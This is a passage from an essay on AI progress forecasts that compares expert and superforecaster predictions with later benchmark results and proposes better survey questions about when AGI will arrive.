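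*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes superforecasters' explanations for their answers, though its publisher, Good Judgment, employs superforecasters and so has an interest in the matter. Many who gave early dates, such as 2028, thought the test favoured machines. The human score came from a single round in 2024, many questions were about weather, sport or financial data, and new AI systems could try every two weeks until one got lucky. The early dates were therefore partly a forecast that AI would improve and partly a criticism of the test.

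In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters but not clearly surpassed them. In reply, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeated the objection to the frozen human score. A reader who looked only at the dates, and not the reasons, would conclude that AI was ahead of schedule and miss that some superforecasters had expected this result and had explained in advance why it wouldn't impress them.

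### Have recent forecasts been any good?

Survey answers are worth reading carefully only if they contain some information about the future. Nobody can check a forecast for 2057 yet, but the target dates of many short-range forecasts by similar people have passed.

Epoch AI reviewed predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The AI Digest had recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter. They were young and had short horizons, with half expecting HLMI by 2030. These are their median forecasts for five tests of AI ability.

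| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, and none was absurd. The same forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn a combined $16 billion a year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the share who did.

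The most important result for interpreting horizons is that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the test scores about equally well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that accurate forecasts on the tests would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030, but people with later dates can make the same argument for theirs. Epoch AI explains that two people may expect the same test scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI, because one of them thinks the tests are weak evidence of how close it is. They disagree about what remains once AI has passed the tests, and a year of test results doesn't settle that.

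LEAP's experts greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve on several measures of ability. In Wave 4, late in 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard section of a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The section had only 15 problems, and the model solved five, so the result may overstate how far progress outpaced the forecast. The median expert also expected 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

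Wave 8 contains another example. Experts predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. The panelists had seen several earlier forecasts turn out too low, and most apparently still hadn't corrected enough.

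The largest miss was in mathematics. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. At a constant hazard rate, that implies about a 6% chance by September 2026, when OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution. Todd also reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem of this kind in about 2054. In the 2023 wave, the date had been 2050. Less than two years before OpenAI's solution, the horizon was therefore about 30 years and had not shrunk since the previous year.

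These misses aren't independent. Better reasoning and programming skills would raise all these scores together, so the misses are weaker evidence than the same number of separate failures would be. Forecasters also don't always err in the same direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

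The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a wider range of subjects. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament of 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by 2025. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups expected too little of AI on that question, but too much of climate technology. Experts thought machines would be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecasts, but it didn't beat that rule either.

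The Institute also compared people's accuracy on the short-range questions with their forecasts of long-term risks such as extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, so a good record over three years gave little help in choosing among forecasts for 2100.

### Discard the long horizons, or keep them?

There is a reasonable case for ignoring answers like "2050". Sarma and colleagues point out that there are almost no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate new ones against. People with short and long horizons have been about equally accurate over one year, and accuracy over three years doesn't show whose long-range views to trust. The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded, and an expert can push back the expected date for solving a hard problem when the solution is less than two years away. Such dates might do harm if readers mistake a guess for a measurement.

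AI Impacts argues for keeping experts' guesses about when AGI will arrive. Governments and companies have to act on some assumption about the date, and even doing nothing depends on one. If they discard the experts' guesses, they will act on someone else's, probably without writing it down. AI Impacts thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than that, though it asks readers to treat them as rough estimates.

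The second case is stronger, provided that people use the numbers only for decisions that don't require a precise estimate. Suppose that Wave 8's 20% chance of AGI by 2039 could be off by a factor of two in either direction, so that the right figure is anywhere from 10% to 40%. A government should prepare a contingency plan anywhere in that range. Sarma and colleagues compare this to planning for a war over Taiwan, which defence ministries do without agreeing on how likely one is. But a pension fund deciding whether to rely on wages in 2045 would act very differently at 10% and at 40%, and Wave 8 isn't precise enough to settle which figure it should use.

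The median LEAP expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so few of them can be confident that it's impossible. Most also disagree with the heads of AI companies who expect it within a few years. Experts have recently predicted advances in AI too late far more often than too early, so it makes sense to lean somewhat earlier than 2057. How much earlier is a matter of judgment, because the forecasts that failed were about tests and mathematics problems, and nobody knows how far the same error extends to a definition of AGI that covers every desk job.

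### Questions that would reveal more

Surveyors could learn much more from the same panelists by asking for the beliefs that a time horizon leaves out. titotal suggests splitting the scenario question into parts. Panelists would first give their own probability of rapid progress, then say how likely the panel is to choose "rapid", or what share would choose it if progress really were rapid. The first question gives the expert's own opinion, and surveyors can score the answers to the later ones.

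Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did ask people for their own probabilities of much the same three scenarios. The average economist gave 61% to moderate and rapid progress combined, while the corresponding share of panelists in the disputed LEAP question was 72%. The two surveys questioned different people several months apart, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, but it suggests that the error didn't change the overall result.

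**Named obstacles.** As well as a date, a surveyor could ask what stands in the way of AGI and how the date would change if that obstacle were gone. LEAP has begun to do this. It had panelists list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words and turned the lists into forecasting questions, and in Wave 8 it asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The next step would be to ask an expert who says "2050" what her date would be if someone solved her main obstacle in 2028. If she says 2033, she expected to spend most of her original horizon waiting for that one discovery, as the pathway reading holds. If she says 2047, she has other reasons for the delay, and the surveyor can ask what they are.

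Yudkowsky asked his panel to name something they were sure AI wouldn't do within two years. In a survey, people could instead give probabilities for a fixed list of feats and add one of their own, without the embarrassment of answering in front of rivals. The AI Futures Project and the AI Digest already run a yearly survey with questions about test scores, revenue and public opinion. Asking for each person's AGI date alongside such questions would show whether people with long horizons also have definite expectations about the near future. Because answers about small probabilities depend so much on the format, half the respondents should answer in odds, such as 1 in 50.

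**Forecasts that depend on funding.** A government learns little from a forecast of a 20% chance about how it could change that chance, as Sarma and colleagues complain. They recommend asking how the dates would change under different investment or diplomatic policies, much as the American fusion planners of 1976 gave a separate date for each budget. Readers can also use the answers to check whether an expert's forecasts are consistent. If she gives a 30% chance of a large cut in AI investment, and puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 10% with the cut and 30% without it, her overall chance should be 24%.

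If the surveyor writes only "suppose that investment halves", a sensible respondent will imagine why, and the most likely reason is that AI has disappointed investors. If she then gives a later date for AGI, it would reflect that disappointment as well as the lower investment. The surveyor has to specify a cause unrelated to AI's progress, such as a financial crisis that began elsewhere.

Karger and colleagues used conditional questions, asking for economic forecasts under each of their three scenarios. The experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. Growth forecasts for 2050 alone would have shown the disagreement but not its source. The same design could show whether two researchers who say "2035" and "2060" disagree about the missing ideas, the money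 or the meaning of AGI.
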